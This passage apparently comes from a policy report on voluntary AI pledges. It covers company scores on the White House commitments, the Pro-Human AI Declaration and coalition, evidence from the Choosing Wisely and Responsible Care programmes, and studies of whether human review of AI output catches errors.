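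Apple lost another four points on labelling AI-generated content. It planned to mark AI-generated images in their metadata, but the researchers found no evidence that it had started. Anthropic got all four of these points without labelling anything, because it makes no audio or image models and the researchers gave full marks where a commitment didn't apply. If they had left those four indicators out, Anthropic's score would have been

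(24 − 4) / (30 − 4) = 20 / 26 ≈ 76.9%,

almost the same as Google's, which earned its labelling points with a working watermark.

The rule helped Palantir even more. Seven of its 14 points in the detailed results are for commitments that didn't apply to it. Three of those seven are for protecting model weights, which didn't apply because Palantir doesn't appear to develop large models. Wang and colleagues counted these three points in some figures but not others, so the paper has two averages for weight security, 22.9% and 17%, and either one makes it the lowest-scoring commitment.

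### The weakest areas

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. Among companies that develop large models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on protecting weights, with two points out of three. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Ten companies had published nothing that earned a point.

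These low scores are hard to interpret, because even a careful company might publish nothing, since details of its defences could help a thief. But each of the three indicators was met by at least one developer, which suggests that companies can describe their security in outline without much danger.

Low scores for third-party reporting are stronger evidence of a real gap. The companies promised to reward outsiders who find flaws in their AI systems, and to include those systems in any reward scheme they already had. A company has good reason to publicise such a reward, because an unknown one attracts few reports. Yet eight of the 16 companies scored zero. Salesforce, for example, had a scheme for software bugs but hadn't specified that it covered AI.

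Professionals are often the first to notice a fault, so they would benefit from good reporting schemes. An interpreter who finds that a tool mistranslates a common Somali phrase could report it, and the developer could fix it for every hospital. The schemes that Wang and colleagues credited were mostly aimed at security researchers, who look for ways to break a system's safeguards, so a mistranslation might not qualify for a reward.

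Red-teaming scored only about one percentage point higher than third-party reporting. Wang and colleagues gave full marks only to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose tests covered all the dangers listed in the commitments.

### What a score based on public documents can miss

The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that did excellent work without disclosing it could score low. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to disclose, but the researchers thought it fair to score disclosure because the companies had made their promises in public and said they valued transparency.

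Scores can also be too generous. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to the government's consortium, whatever they did there. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues chose to credit helpful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined those steps.

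A company with a high total can still omit the information that matters most to a particular user. OpenAI lost five points, two of them for not reporting its model's limitations comprehensively and not describing the uses it was suited to. A law firm deciding whether to let staff use the model for research would want this information. Stability AI, which scored 36.7% overall, got both points.

The biggest limitation is that the scores can't show whether signing changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. The researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments better. The first group's extra time could also explain the gap, but both groups had over a year. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for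 the other ten companies. The forum may have helped its members, or the companies with the largest safety teams may have been the ones to join.

Testing whether the commitments had an effect would require scores from before July 2023 and a comparison group of companies that never signed. As a simpler step, Wang and colleagues recommend that each company publicly report, six months after signing, what it did for each commitment and what it changed because of the commitments. They also recommend precise wording and commitments tailored to what each company does, so that a firm without large models doesn't promise to guard their weights.

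Anthropic already has a web page that shows which of its actions correspond to which of its commitments. The newer promises AI developers have made to a White House task force at least have deadlines.

The scores are now nearly two years out of date, and all of the leading companies have since released much more capable models. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) summarises a more recent study of what 13 model providers disclose about the effects of their models. The study found that people outside the companies know more than ever about how customers use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still don't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Professional bodies need figures on both to decide how closely their members should check a tool. The study didn't rescore companies on the White House commitments, so it can't show whether any of them has improved on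 its 2024 score.

### Companies kept out: the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, helped coordinate the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which does not ask AI companies for voluntary commitments. Its supporters finalised the text in New Orleans in January 2026 and published it on 4 March. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the supporters. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists no major AI developer among its organisations.

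Because the group left the companies out, it could demand things the Partnership on AI could hardly have agreed on. The 33 principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) include a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They also include criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

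Several principles deal with human control:

- People choose what to delegate to AI, and have the authority and capacity to override it.
- Human operators can promptly shut down powerful systems.
- Developers don't build systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.
- Outside reviewers with the power to prohibit a highly autonomous system examine it before development, if it isn't obvious that people can control it.

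Most professional pledges don't mention capacity, so this is an improvement, but the principles don't specify which people should have control. If a clinic's records software gains an AI feature through an update, the "human operators" who can shut it down might be the clinic's staff or the software company's engineers. If a nurse sees the feature adding false allergies to patients' records, the clinic needs to be able to shut it down. A law based on this principle would have to specify who has that power.

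### When AI does a fiduciary's work

Some professionals have fiduciary duties, meaning the law requires them to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. The declaration's "AI Loyalty" principle requires an AI system that does the work of such a profession to fulfil all of the profession's duties, including taking proper care, disclosing conflicts of interest and obtaining informed consent. The examples given are health, finance, law and therapy.

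Suppose that someone asks a chatbot where to invest $20,000 for 20 years. Two funds both earn 5% a year before fees. One charges 0.2% a year, and the other charges 1% and pays the chatbot's owner a commission. After fees, the investor would end up with roughly

20,000 × 1.048^20 ≈ $51,100 in the cheaper fund, or
20,000 × 1.04^20 ≈ $43,800 in the dearer one.

A human adviser with a fiduciary duty couldn't recommend the more expensive fund just to earn the commission, and would have to disclose it. Under the AI Loyalty principle, the chatbot would have to follow the same rules, which could save the investor about $7,300.

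A chatbot can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so a person or company has to be responsible for what it does. The Future of Life Institute text rules out legal personhood for AI and makes both developers and deployers liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, but it doesn't divide responsibility between them. If a law firm relies on a research tool that misses an important case, the firm's lawyers already owe the client a duty of care. The tool's maker might now owe one too, and each would have a reason to blame the other.

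The principle would have the most effect where no professional is involved, such as when software completes a whole tax return. A law requiring such software to meet an accountant's duties would close the gap in the tax rules. It would also raise the software companies' costs, and some people who can't afford an accountant might lose a cheap service that was usually right.

Another principle is that AI systems should identify themselves as "not a professional". This fits with AI Loyalty if the law treats the label as information for the user, but would undermine it if companies could use the label as a disclaimer, as many do now when they tell users not to rely on a chatbot for legal or medical advice.

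### What the signatories accept

Supporters of the Pro-Human Declaration agree "with the spirit" of its principles, so they can still disagree with particular ones. Most of the principles are demands on AI companies and lawmakers, so a teachers' union can support all 33 even if its members let a chatbot mark essays without reading the essays themselves. A few, such as labelling AI-generated content, could apply to the supporters' own work, but supporters haven't promised to follow them.

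An earlier letter from the institute is a reason not to read much into signatures. In 2023, the institute asked AI laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who went on to found an AI company, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

Hardin reports that in polling on the declaration, 83% of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". This helps show politicians that the subject is popular, but they learn less from it about how voters would react to drawbacks such as slower or more expensive services.

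Unions can also influence AI through their contracts with employers. Speakers at the Partnership on AI's forum in July 2026 observed that workers rarely have much say over AI in their own workplaces, but the Partnership also reported that a writers' guild had won protections through collective bargaining. An employer that breaks such an agreement can face a grievance or a strike, so the agreement protects the people it covers without a new law.

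### The coalition of September 2026

More than 50 organisations launched the Pro-Human AI Coalition on 15 September 2026 (Project Liberty, *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI*, 2026). Its co-founders include Frank McCourt of the technology campaign group Project Liberty and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Both groups also backed the Pro-Human Declaration.

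The Pro-Human AI Coalition has five lines of work: coordinating policy, designing AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", working with countries other than the United States and China, developing campaign messages, and increasing demand for better AI products. The work on demand could matter most to professionals. If several hundred hospitals and law firms demanded the same contract terms, such as advance notice before a tool changes, a developer would find it hard to refuse them all. The coalition hasn't announced a plan to do this.

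Some organisations both work with the companies and campaign against them. The Future of Life Institute, the Canadian research institute Mila and the philanthropic group Omidyar Network are all on the coalition's steering committee and on the Partnership on AI's 2025 list of partners. Belonging to both makes sense because they can get access to the companies' staff through the Partnership and press for laws that those companies oppose through the coalition.

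No law or company policy can yet be confidently traced to the declaration or the coalition. Five days after the declaration came out, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute to produce training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. This is the closest candidate because it addresses one of the declaration's concerns, but it isn't a law, and the governor may have planned it before March.

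The activist group Ekō is still asking a million people to sign the declaration before it goes to policymakers and company executives (Ekō, *Pro Human Declaration*). Even if a legislature later requires AI labels or off-switches, the declaration may deserve little of the credit, since the European Union had adopted labelling rules before the New Orleans meeting.

On the day the coalition launched, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory organisation, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and can fine them or bar them from the industry. The authority has that power because federal law requires most brokers to join. An AI company could leave a voluntary organisation to avoid a fine, so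 Congress would need to make membership compulsory. Even then, the declaration's supporters would probably object, because the declaration calls for independent oversight and rejects "industry self-regulation".

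## Doctors and chemical makers: older pledges whose effects were measured

Few of the AI coalitions are old enough to have results, but researchers have followed two older voluntary programmes for years. In Choosing Wisely, which began in 2012, American medical societies listed tests and treatments that doctors should question. In Responsible Care, which began in 1989, American chemical makers promised to improve their environmental and safety record. Outsiders could use insurance claims to check whether doctors ordered fewer needless scans, and official pollution data to check whether factories released fewer toxic chemicals.

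### Lists of things to question

The ABIM Foundation, a medical charity, launched Choosing Wisely, in which each participating society drew up a "Top 5" list of practices to avoid. Every item had to be within the control of the society's own specialty, according to *Communicating information about "what not to do" to consumers*. News publishers, by contrast, backed AI principles addressed entirely to AI developers.

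The campaign grew to more than 80 specialist organisations and over 600 recommendations, according to the ABIM Foundation's *Health Systems are using Choosing Wisely Recommendations*. Societies could still choose items that cost their members little. BenefitsPRO's *Reducing low-value care* (2021) describes a study of 626 recommendations, which found that most named services were revenue-neutral for the society concerned. Even a cheap test can cause harm if it leads to further care. The study rated 388 of the 626 (62%) as likely to do this, as when an unnecessary scan shows a harmless spot and the patient then has a biopsy.

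### Seven services, two small declines

In 2015 Alan Rosenberg of the insurer Anthem and his colleagues published an early test of the campaign. They used claims for about 25 million insured people to track seven services from the lists for at least ten quarters each, according to AuntMinnie's *Choosing Wisely drives down imaging use*. The data start in 2010 or 2011, depending on the service, and end in 2013.

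| Service that doctors should question | What happened to its use |
|---|---|
| Scans for an uncomplicated headache | Fell from 14.9% to 13.4% |
| Heart scans for people with no history of heart problems | Fell from 10.8% to 9.7% |
| Tests for human papillomavirus in women under 30 | Rose |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers for people with certain chronic conditions | Rose |
| Scans for low back pain without warning signs | No clear change |
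| Chest X-rays before surgery for patients with an unremarkable history | No clear change |
| Antibiotics for sinusitis | No clear change |

The Hospitalist's *Have the Choosing Wisely campaign recommendations led to changes in practice?* gives the sizes of the two declines. Each is about a tenth of the earlier rate. For headache scans,

(14.9 − 13.4) / 14.9 ≈ 10%.

So among 1,000 patients with an uncomplicated headache, 15 fewer had a scan and 134 still did. *Choosing Wisely in the real world* (Today's Hospitalist, 2016) describes the effects as marginal.

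The campaign may not have caused even those two declines. The societies published their lists for every doctor in the country, so Rosenberg's team had no comparison group, and headache scans might have been becoming less common anyway. However, the data end less than two years after the launch, and doctors can take longer than that to change a habit.

### Publishing a list and changing a routine

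Besides circulating the lists, some hospitals took unnecessary tests off their standard order forms, added prompts to the ordering software, showed doctors their own ordering figures, or appointed a respected local doctor to lead the change. Cliff, Avanceña and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Choosing Wisely Interventions on Low-Value Medical Services*, reviewed 131 articles on the results in the United States.

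| What the organisation did | Share that got the intended result |
|---|---|
| Only circulated the recommendations | 13% |
| Took active steps of any kind | 65% |
| Took one kind of active step | 47% |
| Combined several kinds | 77% |

The success rates are probably too high. Only 17% of the studies had a control arm, hospitals that run such projects tend to be keen on them, and teams whose projects fail have less reason to write them up. The ABIM Foundation also supported the research. The ranking is more credible than the rates, because researchers who wanted to make the campaign look good would be unlikely to report the 13% figure.

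Other reviews reached similar conclusions, with exceptions. *De-implementation of healthcare interventions post-COVID-19*, a 2026 paper on a similar English programme, cites a Dutch programme that used education, local champions and changed care pathways, and reduced inappropriate care in five of its eight projects. According to *Interventions to reduce low-value imaging*, education alone often had no effect on the number of scans, although one American medical centre halved its scans that way. Software that advised doctors cut scans by 31% at one hospital, feedback cut them by 38% at another, and requiring doctors to take an extra step before ordering cut them by 48% at a Canadian centre.

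It is still easier to write a rule than to make it part of daily work. A survey of New England emergency departments, *"Choosing Wisely" Imaging Recommendations*, got replies from 169 of the 195. Of those that replied, 60% had acted on at least one of five recommendations about scans. The most common method was a written guideline, policy or pathway, used in 57% of departments, while 40% gave individual doctors feedback and 28% had put advice into the ordering software.

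Most of the AI coalitions have so far taken the approach that led to the 13% result. They have published principles, and in some cases guides, and left members to build the prompts and feedback themselves.

### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, observes that they emerge in industries that citizens and governments think lack self-control.

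Responsible Care was far more detailed than the Venice Pledge or the Paris Charter, with ten principles and six codes that together listed more than 100 management practices. But the codes specified what a company should do, not how much it should achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

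Companies also graded themselves. Every year, each chief executive signed a report on the company's progress and sent it to the association, which offered help to any that seemed slow. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and as of 2000 the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

### Members against the rest of the industry

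King and Lenox had data from before the programme began, because American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the federal government every year since 1987. Their study covers 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, which left a large comparison group.

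A big pesticide factory will release more chemicals than a small soap factory, however well it is run. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by its toxicity and worked out what a plant of a given size and product type would normally release. They scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that level.

Larger and better-known firms were more likely to be members, as were firms that polluted more than similar firms. Neither of two statistical models showed any sign that membership helped. In one, members cleaned up more slowly after joining than non-members did. The other, which compares each firm mainly with its own earlier record, showed no significant effect, but few firms joined or left in those years, so it had little data for detecting one.

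Over the same decade, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Without the comparison group, the association could have cited that fall as proof that the pledge worked.

The result can be read in other ways. Members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their releases more carefully. The programme may also have helped indirectly. After 1990, non-members improved faster while members kept to their old pace, and King and Lenox suggest that campaigners may have turned their attention to firms outside the programme. If so, comparing members with non-members understates how much the programme reduced pollution.

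A more basic difficulty is self-selection. Firms that were struggling to cut pollution may have joined to get help, in which case they would have lagged with or without the programme. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the programme's effect from this self-selection. They looked for instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but do not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose Dow faces pressure from regulators over a plant in New Jersey. Dow must cut pollution there anyway, so joining requires less extra work, and once it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The method would give wrong results if Dow applied what it learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, but their statistical checks found no sign of a problem.

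In the working paper, which covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no reduction. The effect of membership plausibly ranged from 2% less pollution per employee to 12% more. Their final estimate, published in 2013 from a larger set of plants, was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress.

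The same two economists found a better result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents. The most likely explanation for the difference is that accidents are expensive for the company, while lawful emissions cost it almost nothing. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and stops production, so a manager who picks up a safety tip at an association meeting has a strong reason to use it.

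### What outside certification changed

The association told its critics in 2002 that it had replaced the codes with a modern management system and begun adding outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Compulsory certification of that system started in 2005. Independent auditors had to visit every member's headquarters and plants by the end of 2007, and members must renew the certificate every three years.

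King welcomed the changes. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he described early signs that members had become more likely to run management systems that cut toxic waste. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' plants and others before and after 2005, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect from certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect.

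What the auditors examine probably explains much of this. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, an early draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), describes a certificate for having a system that sets goals and reviews them. The certificate sets no limit on emissions, so a plant can pass even if its emissions are high. The Joint Commission's AI certificate for hospitals has a similar design.

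Certification also had less to add by 2002, because government rules then covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. Outside audits sometimes have better results. In two careful studies cited in the draft, plants certified under ISO 14001, the international standard on which the chemical certificate was modelled, cut their pollution more than uncertified ones.

### Why weak performers join

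Chemical companies share a reputation. After Bhopal, investors marked down the shares of other chemical firms as well as Union Carbide's, as Lenox (2003) recalls in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*. A firm that cleans up pays the whole cost, while its competitors share the benefit to the industry's reputation. Every firm is therefore tempted to leave the work to others. It can do this outside the programme, but doing it as a member is more profitable because the firm also gets credit for belonging.

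Membership is most useful to firms with dirty plants. These firms are more likely to face lawsuits or protests, and their lawyers can cite membership as evidence that they followed accepted practice. The scheme therefore attracts the firms its organizers least want, which economists call adverse selection. A firm that feels protected by membership may also take less care, which economists call moral hazard.

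Three invented firms illustrate the choice. Each pays $0.5 million a year in fees if it joins, and a firm that stays out has a payoff of zero. The association may also run checks, which catch a non-complying member 60% of the time. It publicly expels any member it catches. The expelled firm loses the benefit of membership, and bad publicity costs it $4 million a year.

| Firm | Benefit of membership | Cost of complying | Join and comply | Join and ignore the code, no checks | Join and ignore the code, with checks |
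|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 (it already meets the code) | +0.5 | Doesn't arise | Doesn't arise |
| Average | 3 | 2 | +0.5 | +2.5 | −1.7 |
| Dirty | 4 | 5 | −1.5 | +3.5 | −1.3 |

With no checks, all three firms join and only the clean one keeps the promise. The dirty firm gains the most. With checks, the average firm's return from ignoring the code becomes

0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 − 0.5 = −1.7,

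so it does better by complying. The dirty firm loses money whether it complies or cheats, and it stays out. Membership then tells outsiders something, and it should become worth more to the clean firm.

But in this example, the average firm complies only if the chance of getting caught is above about 29%, and the dirty firm stays away only if that chance is above about 44%. If an association audits every firm but never expels or names any, the result is the same as in the "no checks" column, however thorough its audits are. Checks also don't clean up the dirty firm, which keeps polluting outside the programme, where only the law can restrain it.

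Limited evidence suggests that expelling members may help keep dirtier firms out of a trade association's programme. Lenox and Nash compared four such programmes, using data on more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one attracted dirtier firms and another attracted cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided the dirtier firms had a history of expelling members, but with only four programmes, something else about those industries could explain the pattern.

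King and Lenox also point to American nuclear power, where the industry's own institute inspects plants and is widely credited with making them safer. The institute had a regulator's backing. Twice it passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies, and they competed less than chemical makers do. A coalition of several hundred newsrooms or clinics would be much harder to police.

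### Counting scans, counting judgement

King and Lenox warned that in many industries "an investigation such as ours would be almost impossible". Their study depended on a legal duty to report emissions, and Rosenberg's on bills that doctors already had to send to an insurer. Nobody has to report how carefully a person read what an AI system produced. An approval log records only that somebody signed. Counting corrections wouldn't reveal much more, because a good tool needs few of them and an editor with a quota can always make trivial ones.

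The contrast isn't absolute. Scan figures contain some judgement too. An insurance claim shows that a patient had a scan, but classifying the headache as uncomplicated depends on what the doctor wrote down. Compliance with several of the AI promises is also as easy to count as scans. Researchers could follow the chemical studies almost step by step to count the outlets that publish a register of their AI systems, the flagged newspaper articles that carry a disclosure, or the hospitals that have tested a tool on their own patients.

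The incentives in AI pledges look more like those for chemical emissions than those for medical scans. A doctor who skips a needless scan usually loses no income, because of how the medical societies chose their lists, whereas an employer pays for every hour that staff spend checking AI output. The chemical studies suggest that the effects of a pledge will depend on the kind of mistake. A made-up case in a court filing, like a plant accident, embarrasses those responsible, so law firms have their own reasons to use a coalition's advice on preventing it. A mistranslated symptom is more like a lawful emission, because it harms the patient and the clinic may never hear about it. A clinic can therefore join a coalition and ignore its advice on such mistakes without losing anything, unless someone from outside tests the translations.

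## Whether human review keeps humans in control

Suppose a hospital keeps its promise to have a doctor review every AI output before anyone acts on it. The doctor can reject any output, but she controls the result only if she can usually tell which outputs are wrong and leaves the correct ones alone.

Automation bias can lead a doctor to miss a problem because the tool raised no alert, or to follow the tool's wrong advice despite evidence against it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research on pilots, soldiers and medical staff that traces both mistakes to people paying less attention where a machine is usually right.

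### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good.

**Governments treat human involvement as what makes an algorithm acceptable.** Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. A promise of human oversight similarly lets members of the professional coalitions adopt AI and still reassure their clients, though most of the coalitions also promise testing and training.

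People can't oversee these tools reliably. London police officers believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as they were right. American judges often overrule risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores favored release. Training reduces automation bias without removing it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. Green also sees a built-in difficulty, because an agency buys a tool that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to find the tool's mistakes.

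Green's premise that people cannot reliably catch a machine's errors is too broad. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which operators did catch them, and Green himself cites child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania who overrode many of them. Much of his evidence also comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will offend again, which nobody can look up, whereas a lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes.

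**Green argues that ineffective oversight gives false security, which leads agencies to adopt tools they should have rejected.** In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score that never alters a sentence is useless, while one that does raises the court's concerns about errors and bias again. He shows convincingly that officials use oversight to defend their tools, but not that they would have dropped the tools otherwise. Some flawed tools may also be better than the unaided judgement they replace.

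**The blame falls on the person with the least influence.** Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Rules can place duties on firms as well as on individuals, as the surveyors' standard does.

Green wants agencies to justify each tool in writing, show by experiment that staff can oversee it, and get public approval before using it. He doesn't want algorithms to run without people. A small clinic or public relations firm couldn't run an oversight experiment, but a coalition could run one for all its members.

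### What doctors do with wrong advice

Several trials have tested the second premise on doctors using language models. In one, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors got sound advice. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

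The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and the others 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the loss on each was about

14.0 × 6 / 3 = 28 points.

But nobody in the trial worked without AI, so part of the gap may exist because the second group missed out on correct advice, rather than because wrong advice misled them. A doctor who sensibly ignored the wrong advice could still score lower than a colleague who had been given the right answer.

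Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by recording each doctor's answer before and after the AI's advice. They gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 questions each. After answering alone, each doctor saw an AI tool's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

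In 48 cases the doctor started out right and the tool was wrong.

| Doctor's view of the tool's sources | Cases | Doctor kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source supported the tool's answer | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| At least one source supported it | 23 | 8 (35%) |

The numbers are small, and the questions with plausible sources may have been harder. But these doctors formed their own view before checking the sources, as most guidance recommends, and a source that seemed to fit still led most of them to abandon a correct answer.

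Results in pathology vary widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed their answer to agree with it 67 times, and 38 of those changes were from right to wrong. Time pressure didn't make such changes more common, but it made the resulting estimates worse. A trial of a more accurate tool for lung samples went better. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assessments, and pathologists went wrong by adopting its error in only 12. A more accurate tool gives people fewer wrong suggestions to follow, even if they are no more vigilant.

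Warnings can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. The half who also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each piece of advice scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Three other language models supplied the ratings, so the doctors supervised one AI better by relying on others. This will work less well for mistakes that all the models share.

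### People with AI against AI alone

People working with an AI tool don't always do better than the tool alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

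The same researchers repeated their analysis for generative AI in October 2026. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) draws on 420 papers, which AI agents found and read. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone.

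Most of these experiments gave people advice on a task, which isn't quite the same as asking them to approve finished work. But the pattern also appears in medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming an opinion. However, the doctors using AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

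The dermatology study allows a rough check of the same kind. Three doctors rated the sources on 192 of its questions. The tool was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of them found a supporting source (80.2% of the total) and on 65.8% of the rest, so its own accuracy was about

0.802 × 0.929 + 0.198 × 0.658 ≈ 88%.

The doctors' final accuracy was 82.6%, on a somewhat larger set of questions. They would probably have scored higher by copying every answer the tool gave. The tool ran on a fairly weak model, and with GPT-5 the same system got 93% on a larger set of similar questions.

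### Reviewing 1,000 outputs

A hypothetical example shows how review can make a good tool's results worse. An AI tool produces 1,000 outputs, 2% of them wrong. A reviewer correctly fixes 60% of the errors but also wrongly changes 1% of the sound outputs. All errors are equally harmful.

The reviewer catches 12 of the 20 errors and misses eight. Of the 980 sound outputs, she spoils 9.8 on average. The total afterwards is

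8 + 9.8 = 17.8 errors,

compared with 20 if nobody had reviewed anything. She made about 22 changes, which would look diligent in a log, but nearly half of them did damage.

| Situation | Errors before review | Caught | Sound outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 12 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| Better tool (1% wrong) | 10 | 6 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
| Less time (reviewer catches 30%) | 20 | 6 | 9.8 | 23.8 |
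| Better tool and less time | 10 | 3 | 9.9 | 16.9 |
| Better tool, less time, and the reviewer spoils only 0.2% | 10 | 3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |

Review breaks even when the errors caught equal the sound outputs spoiled. If the tool's error rate is p, that happens when

0.60 × p = 0.01 × (1 − p), so p = 0.01 / 0.61 ≈ 1.6%.

Below 1.6%, this reviewer does more harm than good. If she catches only 30% of errors, the break-even point rises to about 3.2%.

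Managers are also tempted to cut review time when the tool is better. At two minutes per output, 1,000 checks take 2,000 minutes. With the original tool, the reviewer works 2,000 / 12 minutes, or nearly three hours, for each error she catches. With the better tool, she works more than five and a half hours per error and spends most of her day with no mistakes to find, so her attention will probably lapse.

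The last row of the table suggests a remedy, which is for reviewers to change an output only when they have solid evidence against it. A reviewer who does this can be useful even if she misses most errors. The break-even point also depends on how serious the errors are. If each error she catches would have done five times as much harm as each one she introduces, the break-even point in the original example falls from 1.6% to about 0.3%. That could easily be true in a hospital where the tool's errors are missed cancers and the reviewer's are unnecessary second scans. The break-even point would not fall for an editor who replaces correct figures with wrong ones, because the errors she introduces are as harmful as the ones she catches.

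All these percentages are assumptions, and few organisations know their own figures. A firm that measures only how often its AI tool is wrong can't tell which row of the table applies to it.

### Whether people lose the skill to check

Reviewers need to be able to do the work themselves, and they may get worse at it if a machine does most of it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. From late 2021 the centres used AI only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced.

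Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The result is worrying because these doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

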